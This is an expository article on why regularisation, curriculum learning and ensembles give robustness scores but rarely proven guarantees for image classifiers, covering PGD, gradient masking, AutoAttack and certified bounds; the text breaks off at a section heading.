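# Why training-based robustness methods such as regularisation, curriculum learning and ensembles rarely yield strong guarantees

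## What is a guarantee of robustness, and what does a test score show instead?

Robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change. Some changes happen without anyone intending them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns in a simulator and then has to work in the real world, which the simulator only approximates and which also changes over time. Other changes are deliberate, as in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. The alteration may also be visible, such as a few stickers on a stop sign that any driver would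 still recognise.

Developers can train or combine models in several ways to reduce the harm such changes do. Regularisation favours smoother or simpler functions by adding a term to the training loss or limiting the model. Curriculum learning presents the training cases in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. These methods often raise the score on a robustness test, but a guarantee requires proof, either of a statement about every input in a stated set or of a bound on the chance of failure under stated assumptions. How far a score can stand in for a guarantee depends on what the score measures.

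### What the attacker may know and change

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and what he may change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Attackers in practice usually have black-box access, as Anderson and colleagues note, but researchers test against white-box attackers to see how the model performs in the worst case.

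The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the model should withstand. It is usually a small region around the original, and its shape depends on the distance measure. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so an ℓ∞ set of radius 8/255 contains every image in which no colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. For an input with only two values, the three regions are a square, a circle and a diamond.

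The radius has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, making them impossible to tell apart, so the 70% only reflected a weak attack.

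A guarantee for a small ℓ∞ set does not cover stickers on a stop sign, rotations or most shifts of colour, because they lie outside the set. In *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. For natural corruptions of images, the benchmark uses no attacker and reports accuracy averaged over types of corruption and levels of severity.

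### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low score. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $D$ for the distribution that inputs and labels come from. Ordinary training aims at a low expected loss:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

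The robust loss lets an attacker alter each input first, by any change $\delta$ from the set $S$ of allowed changes:

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\,\Big]$$

The maximum sits inside the expectation, so each input contributes its loss under its own worst alteration. Suppose an image has 1,000 allowed versions, and the model's loss is 0.01 on 999 of them and 5 on the last. The average loss over the versions is about 0.015, but the image contributes 5 to the robust loss.

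Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the robust loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\,\Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. In the inner maximisation, an attacker tries to find the worst version of each input, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those versions.

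The objective is attractive because a small value would guarantee robustness. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. When the model picks a wrong class, the correct one has at most half the probability, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If a share $q$ of inputs have some allowed change that causes an error, then $\rho$ is at least $0.69\,q$. A robust loss of 0.07 would therefore mean that an attacker could cause errors on at most about one input in ten, by any method.

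In practice, nobody computes $\rho$. The loss of a deep network, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks, and training replaces the true maximum with the highest point that some attack reaches. The training loss is therefore at most $\rho$ and may be far below it. The theoretical justification for the outer problem is also incomplete. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies updating the parameters with the gradient at the worst input, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions do not hold for their networks, which are not smooth everywhere and for which they have only approximate maxima. The loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily in their experiments, which is good evidence that the training works against the attack in use.

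### How projected gradient descent searches

That attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which remains the basic tool of the field. Against an ℓ∞ set it runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in that direction.
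4. Wherever the result has left the perturbation set, bring it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer is now wrong.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and with $\Pi$ for the return to the set:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The procedure is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single full-size step.

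Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation radius of 8/255. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The last three figures are empirical robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that the testers tried. This share depends on how thoroughly the testers search for damaging changes to the images, as well as on the model.

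To test whether 20 steps came close to the worst case, the same researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from each of two datasets. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this kind of model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later used a stronger set of attacks to reduce the released CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack to 44.04%, about three points below the 47.04% previously reported. But every restart relies on the same model's gradients, so if those are misleading, more restarts will mostly fail in the same way.

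### Gradient masking, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking is the name for that situation: a model's gradients mislead attacks although errors remain nearby, so the model looks more robust than it is. It can happen by accident. Write $z_i$ for the score that the network gives to class $i$ and $p_i$ for the corresponding probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

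$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the expression shrinks towards zero. In ordinary computer arithmetic it often rounds to exactly zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions.

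Croce and Hein ran the experiment in reverse by dividing the scores of a published CIFAR-10 model by 10, 100 and 1,000. Before the division, nearly all entries of the gradient were zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the scores was enough to make the attack work. In their main evaluation, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left this model with 79.67% accuracy, while their full set of attacks left it with 40.22%. Another model in the same evaluation had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under a gradient attack that maximised a different loss.

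Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that has become the standard test of image classifiers:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure on a loss built from the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by another gap between scores so that rescaling cancels out;
- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
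- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks helps because they tend to fail on different models, and on the same model they often succeed on different images. Testers have no settings to tune, which removes one common cause of accidentally weak tests.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks that its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence and can reduce accuracy further. Croce and colleagues describe a model on which the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy by over ten points more than the gradient attacks did. That is suspicious, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one without it. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of the one AutoAttack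 uses, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The public leaderboard that grew out of their work, also called RobustBench, therefore has a separate column for the best known attack on each model. In April 2026, one entry near the top had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under the best known attack, which replaced part of the model with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. Many defences have lost far more than two points to adaptive attacks.

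### Bounds from above and from below

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for ℓp sets even when the network has a single layer, so no known method does it in reasonable time as networks grow. Researchers instead bound it from above and below.

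The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the best wrong one, and an error occurs when it falls below zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, defines the problem as finding the smallest margin, $M$, anywhere in the perturbation set. Any altered input that an attack finds has a margin of at least $M$, so an attack gives an upper bound on $M$. A proof method that does not solve the problem exactly computes a lower bound on $M$. If that lower bound is positive, no allowed change can cause an error.

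Each method is therefore conclusive in one direction only. When an attack succeeds, the input is certainly breakable. When it fails, either the input is safe or the attack was too weak. When a proof succeeds, the input is certainly safe, and when it fails, either the input is breakable or the proof was too loose. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has a proof that the model classifies the whole perturbation set correctly. It follows that

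$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

Take a test on 1,000 images. The model gets 900 right when they are clean. The other 100 count as failures straight away, since the unaltered image belongs to its own perturbation set. The strongest available attack breaks 300 of the 900 and leaves 600. For 420 of those 600 a verifier delivers a proof. That leaves 180 images that nobody has broken and nobody has proven safe. True robust accuracy on these images lies between 42% and 60%, and nothing in the test says where. A better attack can only move images out of the 180 into the broken group, which lowers the 60%. A tighter proof can only move them into the safe group, which raises the 42%. (For new images from the same source, ordinary sampling error adds about three percentage points at either end.)

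The two bounds are sometimes close. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein tested a model trained for provability, using a radius of 0.3. The proven lower bound was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, a gap of 64 images in a test set of 10,000. RobustBench lists a similar case for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 32.24% proven and 32.64% under AutoAttack, but that model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The top entry on the same leaderboard in April 2026 scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, and its listing gives no proven figure. It is probably much more robust than the other CIFAR-10 model, but it lacks a guarantee.

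Some researchers think the upper bound, which comes from attacks, is the one worth reporting. Croce and colleagues leave proofs out of their benchmark because the lower bounds they give are often far below the true robustness, especially for models that weren't trained to be easy to certify, whereas good attacks usually come much closer. Li and colleagues agree that most inexact proof methods cannot certify much for such models, but note that exact methods sometimes confirm high robustness when the network is small enough to use them. This is a fair reason to rank models by attacks, but the ranking is not a guarantee, because testers estimate how close the upper bound is to the true robustness from attacks that failed.

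### What a guarantee can cover

Proven statements about robustness differ in what they guarantee, and the strictest cover every input in a set. When a deterministic verifier returns "safe" for an image, it has proved that no input in that image's perturbation set causes an error. Every other image needs its own proof.

A probabilistic certificate also concerns one input and its perturbation set, but the procedure that issues it uses random sampling and has a small chance of being wrong. In Li and colleagues' definition, the procedure must leave a breakable input uncertified with a probability of at least, say, 99.9%. The randomness comes from the procedure's own sampling, which the attacker can't influence. At that level, one should expect at most about ten false certificates over 10,000 images.

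Other bounds apply to the average loss over a distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Anderson and colleagues survey, trains a model against the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. If the true distribution lies within that distance, the method bounds the average loss on new data. It doesn't bound the loss on any single input, and the image with a loss of 5 on one version in a thousand would barely change the average.

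The simplest bound of this sort comes from medical statistics. Suppose $n$ independent trials produce no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $p\approx 3/n$ when $p$ is small. This is the rule of three, under which one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations, and gave it as valid for $n$ above 30. For example, a hundred operations without an injury are still compatible with an injury rate of 3%.

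The rule requires tests drawn independently from the same source as the later cases, but an attacker searches for inputs that fail. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and within a radius of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of one image. If a tester tries a million random versions without an error, the rule bounds the failing share at about 3 in a million. Some $10^{3774}$ versions could still fail, and the attacker needs only one, which he can search for using the gradient. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient step on each image.

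The rule of three works when the attack is fixed. If a tester chooses one attack program beforehand, runs it on 3,000 fresh images and sees no success, they can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than about one in a thousand images from that source. A program written later would need its own test.

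## How does regularisation make a model steadier, and where does its protection stop?

A test with a fixed set of attacks leaves out the attacks that nobody has written yet. Regularisation offers a possible answer, since a model whose output changes slowly with its input should be harder to fool by any of them. In most of its forms, the term added to the training loss is a penalty $P$:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,P(\theta,x,y)$$

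The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy. The methods differ in what $P$ measures and at which inputs.

### Weight decay

The most familiar penalty is weight decay, $P=\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, the sum of the squares of the model's weights. Its effect on robustness is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, whose margin is $w\cdot x+b$ for one class and the negative of that for the other. If an attacker may move each input value by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin falls by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so any input with a margin above $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ is guaranteed to be safe. Halving $w$ and $b$ also halves the margin and leaves every decision unchanged, so weight decay helps only if it changes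 the weights relative to one another, not just their overall size.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, tested weight decay on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. An earlier linear model had an error rate of 99% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With weight decay, and with starting weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, the rate fell to 59%, while the error on clean images rose from 1.6% to 4%. The attack they used, the fast gradient sign method, is the strongest possible on a linear model under this threat model, so the 59% is exact. But they warned that one score at one radius doesn't establish robustness in general.

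Deep networks lose this convenience because their slope varies from input to input. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, note that weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, mostly fail to make such networks robust. They also fail to cure a common problem of adversarial training called robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training goes on. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) cites earlier experiments to that effect, and reports that changing the network's activation functions to ones with low curvature largely mitigated it. (Strong weight decay has a separate use in protecting small subgroups of the data.)

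### From the input gradient to the worst loss

A more direct approach penalises the model's sensitivity to its input. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and let an attacker add a change $\delta$. If the change is small, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, since every term then adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$. Therefore

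$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$$

Suppose an input has three values, the gradient is $(3,-2,0.5)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attacker raises the first and third values by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which increases the estimated loss by 0.55. The fast gradient sign method makes this change.

A penalty on the gradient thus lowers an estimate of the robust loss without running an attack during training. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the squared length of the gradient, an idea that Drucker and Le Cun had introduced in 1992:

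$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2^2$$

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their penalty on three sets of images of digits and letters. They attacked the models with the fast gradient sign method, a variant that aims at a chosen wrong class, and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. The penalised models held up well against adversarial examples made for other models, and generally beat adversarially trained models when the perturbations were large. The penalised models did much worse against attackers with full access, and Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". The researchers had also chosen the penalty strength $\lambda$ by accuracy on examples transferred from other models, which favoured the test where the method did best.

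The straight-line estimate ignores the curvature of the loss, which can add more to the worst loss than the terms it includes. Suppose a two-class model whose scores are linear in the input gives the correct class a probability of 99%, so its margin is ln 99, about 4.6, and its loss is 0.01. An attacker who can lower the margin by 6 brings it to −1.4, which makes the answer wrong and raises the loss to 1.62. The slope of the loss at the original input is only 1% of the slope of the margin, so the straight-line estimate of the worst loss is 0.01 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.07. That is far below 0.69, the loss at which a two-class model starts to err. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.25, which is still too low to show that the attack succeeds.

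Guo and colleagues' formulas account for the 1%. For a two-class network that is linear around the input, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $\nu$ the length of the margin's gradient. The squared input gradient is $(1-p)^2\nu^2$ and the largest curvature of the loss is $p(1-p)\nu^2$. Both shrink towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, so training can reduce these penalties by making the model more confident, without moving the boundary between the classes. Guo and colleagues also overstate their formula for the distance to the nearest error when they describe it as a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks, because it relies on the second-order estimate of the loss. In the example above, the formula implies that an attacker must lower the margin by 10.8 to cause an error, when 4.6 is enough.

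### Penalising the slope of the scores

The Jacobian penalty avoids the problem with confidence because it applies to the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of slopes with one entry for each pair of class and input value, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised its overall size:

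$$\lVert J(x)\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{d}\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2}$$

They added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished. Their justification is an estimate of the smallest ℓ2 change $d^*$ that causes an error:

$$d^*\gtrsim\frac{\min_{k\ne y}\,(z_y-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F}$$

The distance to an error is at least about the margin divided by the slope, again assuming that the slope stays the same along the way. Jakubovitz and Giryes also use the mean value theorem, but that theorem concerns the slope at some unknown point between the original and the altered input, while their penalty acts on the slope at the original. On MNIST, the average size of the Jacobian in their penalised model was 0.0315 at the original images and 0.055 at images altered by an attack called DeepFool, so the slope was about 75% steeper at the altered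 images.

The difference between a slope at a point and a slope over a region matters even with a single input value. Let the margin be

$$f(x)=1-50x^2$$

and let the data point be $x=0$. The slope is $f'(x)=-100x$, which is zero at the data point, so a slope penalty measured there is already as low as it can go. The straight-line estimate predicts a margin of 1 at any distance. Yet the margin reaches zero at $x=\sqrt{0.02}$, about 0.14, and the answer flips.

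Suppose we bound the slope over the whole interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The steepest slope there is 20, so the margin at any point of the interval is at least $1-20|x|$, which proves safety out to 0.05. Over the shorter interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the bound is 10, which proves safety throughout that interval. Both proofs are valid, though they stop short of the true distance of 0.14. Zero slope at the data point doesn't prove safety at any distance from it. A guarantee needs a bound over a region, which Lipschitz-bounded networks build into the model, but a penalty measured at training points limits the slope at those points. The penalty is also an average over the training set, so it may leave a steep slope at an input the model has never seen.

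### Penalising curvature

In the example, a penalty on curvature would have detected the problem, because the second derivative at 0 is −100. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) first compares a network before and after a few extra rounds of training on adversarial examples. At a radius of 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the single-step attack and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, and the loss was much less curved. When the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped, a single-step attack is almost as effective as one with 20 steps.

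They then asked whether low curvature was itself a cause of the robustness. In the second-order approximation, let $c$ be the rise in loss that would produce an error, $\lVert g\rVert$ the length of the gradient and $\nu$ now the largest curvature of the loss. The smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error is then at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

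With $\lVert g\rVert=1$ and $c=1$, this distance is 1 when there is no curvature and 0.5 when $\nu=4$. Their method, CURE, therefore penalises the change in the gradient over a short step $h$ in a direction $z$:

$$P=\frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\lVert\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The margin $1-2500x^4$ has zero slope and zero curvature at the data point, $x=0$, yet falls to zero at $x=0.14$. CURE can detect the bend because it compares gradients a finite step apart, and this margin's gradient changes over a step of 0.1. But CURE makes this comparison only at the chosen distance from each training point and, to save computation, only along directions where high curvature is likely.

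At 8/255, CURE models kept 36.3% and 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, depending on network size. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%, and ordinary training gave 0%. Curvature therefore accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves, but probably not all of it.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their Jacobian penalty with DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and against these attacks it was a better defence than their own version of adversarial training. Under DeepFool on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average change needed to fool the network from 1.21% of the image's length to 3.42%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised it only to 1.23%.

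Stronger attacks reversed the order. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared several defences on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Single step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
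| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| CURE | 77.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

Even with the strongest Jacobian penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 34 points. Gomes found no signs of gradient masking in the Jacobian-regularised models, and ordinary PGD already exposes most of their weakness. They are a little more robust than an undefended network, but the early attacks, which were measured differently, made the gain look larger than it is. CURE held up much better. However, its lead over adversarial training is weak evidence, because every figure is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, and the adversarially trained model in this comparison is weaker than the published one that kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack.

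### Penalties that search the perturbation set

Some penalties look for trouble throughout the perturbation set. Write $\gamma$ for the largest gap, anywhere in the set, between the true loss and its straight-line estimate:

$$\gamma(x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

For an ℓ∞ set of radius $\varepsilon$, it follows without any approximation that

$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert_1+\gamma(x)$$

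This restores everything that the first-order estimate dropped. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) introduced a penalty of this type, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), which pushes the loss to behave linearly around each training image. It is meant to prevent the gradient masking that can follow adversarial training with few attack steps. Networks trained with LLR were almost as robust to strong attacks as to weak ones, and they withstood strong attacks better than adversarially trained networks did. If $\gamma$ could be computed exactly, the inequality would be a guarantee for that input. But $\gamma$, like the worst loss, is a maximum over the whole set, and a search may underestimate it.

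TRADES, the most widely used method of this kind, faces the same difficulty. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) split the robust error into the natural error, made on unaltered inputs, and the boundary error, which comes from correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the boundary between classes. The resulting loss has a term for each:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

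Here $p(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The penalty doesn't use the correct label. It only discourages the model from changing its answer, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The method won the final round of an adversarial vision contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes how, in practice, training approximates the maximum with a few projected gradient steps.

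Under some settings, the model can learn to defeat that short search instead of becoming steadier. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% under PGD with 10 steps and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so a developer choosing between them by PGD would have picked the less robust model. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the second model's score to 12.2%, a clear sign of gradient masking.

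How often this happens depends on the settings. With 256 images per training step and a learning rate of 0.1, masking appeared in all ten runs at $\beta=1$, in seven of ten at $\beta=3$ and in none at $\beta=6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more common. On CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, it appeared in only one of six runs at $\beta=1$ and in none at the higher values. TRADES is therefore still usable, but its score under PGD is not reliable without a check for masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint on testing methods, still lists this masking among the field's open contradictions.

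Li and her or his co-authors trace the problem to the two halves of the objective. The attack tries to push the probabilities for the clean and altered images apart, while training pulls them together, and training can succeed by making the loss surface so rugged that the attack gets lost. In the unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones. As a warning signal they used a quantity that follows from the first-order link. If the attack stopped at $x^k$, where the gradient is $g_k$, it is

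$$\varepsilon\lVert g_k\rVert_1-(x^k-x)\cdot g_k$$

This measure uses a straight-line approximation at $x^k$ to estimate how much further the loss could rise. A large value shows that the attack has not converged. Adding random noise to the images for the next ten training steps whenever the value passed a threshold raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, the level of the normal runs. However, the value is also zero when the gradient vanishes, as it does in an extremely confident model, so a zero does not prove that the attack has converged.

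Label smoothing, a regulariser that trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence, can mislead attacks in a subtler way. The gradient of the margin has one part from the correct class's score and another from its strongest rival's. When the first is much larger, it may steer the attack away from inputs the model would misclassify. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) identify label smoothing as a major cause of this imbalance. They attacked the two parts separately in 17 adversarially trained models, and six had accuracy more than two percentage points lower than under the best earlier single attack.

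### The gains that remain

Several of these penalties still give real protection against the attacks tried so far. In Gomes's test, a network trained with CURE still classified about a third of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinarily trained one classified none correctly, and CURE needed no full attack during training. Combining a penalty with adversarial training also worked better than either alone in Jakubovitz and Giryes's DeepFool test, where the average change needed to fool the network reached 6.03% of the image's length. The strongest results in Gomes's comparison came from more elaborate methods, several of them built on TRADES. One that adds a large set of unlabelled training images was correct on 57.0% of images under AutoAttack and 88.0% of clean images. Its AutoAttack score is about twice that of plain adversarial training in the same test, though the extra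 data may have contributed as much as the penalty.

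## Does training from easy cases to hard ones secure the hardest cases?

Unlike a penalty, which changes what training minimises, a curriculum mostly keeps the objective and changes the order in which the model sees its training cases. In *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues showed that starting with easy cases can speed up ordinary training and improve accuracy on new data. Early in training, a model may learn little from images that PGD has altered at full strength, so several groups began robustness training with weak attacks and gradually strengthened them. They hoped that a model trained this way would withstand the strongest attack used in training and all weaker ones.

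### Adding attack steps, lesson by lesson

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, measured the strength of an attack by its number of steps. Their attack PGD(k) starts from the original image and takes k steps of size ε/k. Training consists of a series of lessons:

1. In lesson 0, the model trains on unaltered images.
2. In lesson l, it trains on images that PGD(l) has altered.
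3. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer measures accuracy on held-out images under every attack up to PGD(l).
4. When this accuracy has not risen for 10 epochs, the trainer restores the best version of the model and starts the next lesson. On CIFAR-10 the last lesson is number 7.

The model forgot some of what it had learned. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy under PGD(6) fell from close to 100% after lesson 7 to below 10% during lesson 9. Attacks with different step sizes end at different altered images, so resistance to PGD(9) doesn't imply resistance to PGD(6). To counter the forgetting, Cai and colleagues mixed examples from all the lessons so far into each batch. They also rounded every colour value to one of 16 levels before the image entered the network.

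The full method kept 69.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 46.18% for plain adversarial training. To count as correct, an image had to survive PGD with 13 different step counts from 1 to 100, a strong optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), and black-box attacks. Cai and colleagues also tested the ingredients separately, with these accuracies in per cent on the same network:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
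|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.18 | 47.04 |
| Curriculum | 41.40 | 61.25 |
| Mixed batches, no curriculum | 33.82 | 35.33 |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 1.20 | 69.27 |

Without rounding, the curriculum made the model less robust than plain adversarial training. The model with 1.20% accuracy kept 73.05% accuracy against PGD with seven steps or fewer, so it had learned to resist very little beyond the attacks it was trained on.

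The result therefore depends entirely on the rounding. Cai and colleagues argue that rounding leaves the attacker few distinct images, so weak and strong attacks tend to find the same ones. But a radius of 8/255 lets a colour value move across a range about as wide as one level, so nearly every value can still reach two levels. With 3,072 values, that leaves about $10^{925}$ distinct versions of an image. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can hide errors from gradient attacks, and Cai and colleagues list no attack designed to handle this. Their paper also cites earlier work that easily broke rounding when it was the only defence. The 69.27% figure is probably much too high.

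### Strengthening the attack by how well it has searched

More steps do not always make a stronger attack, since they may overshoot. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, instead measured how close the attack had come to a peak of the loss. Their convergence score is a straight-line estimate of how much further the loss could rise, and Li and colleagues later used it as their warning signal in TRADES. In the earlier example, with a gradient of $(3,-2,0.5)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the score starts at 0.55 at the original input. If the gradient stays the same, the score falls to 0.25 once the first value has moved by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, and to zero once all three values have done so.

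Dynamic adversarial training sets a threshold for the score and lowers it as training proceeds. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at epoch 100 of 120. At epoch 50, the attack on each image stops as soon as the score is 0.25 or less.

Wang and colleagues had reason to expect a gain, because a model trained with the single-step attack for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards ended up more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Attacks that are too strong early in training seem to limit the model's final robustness.

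### Stopping at the first mistake

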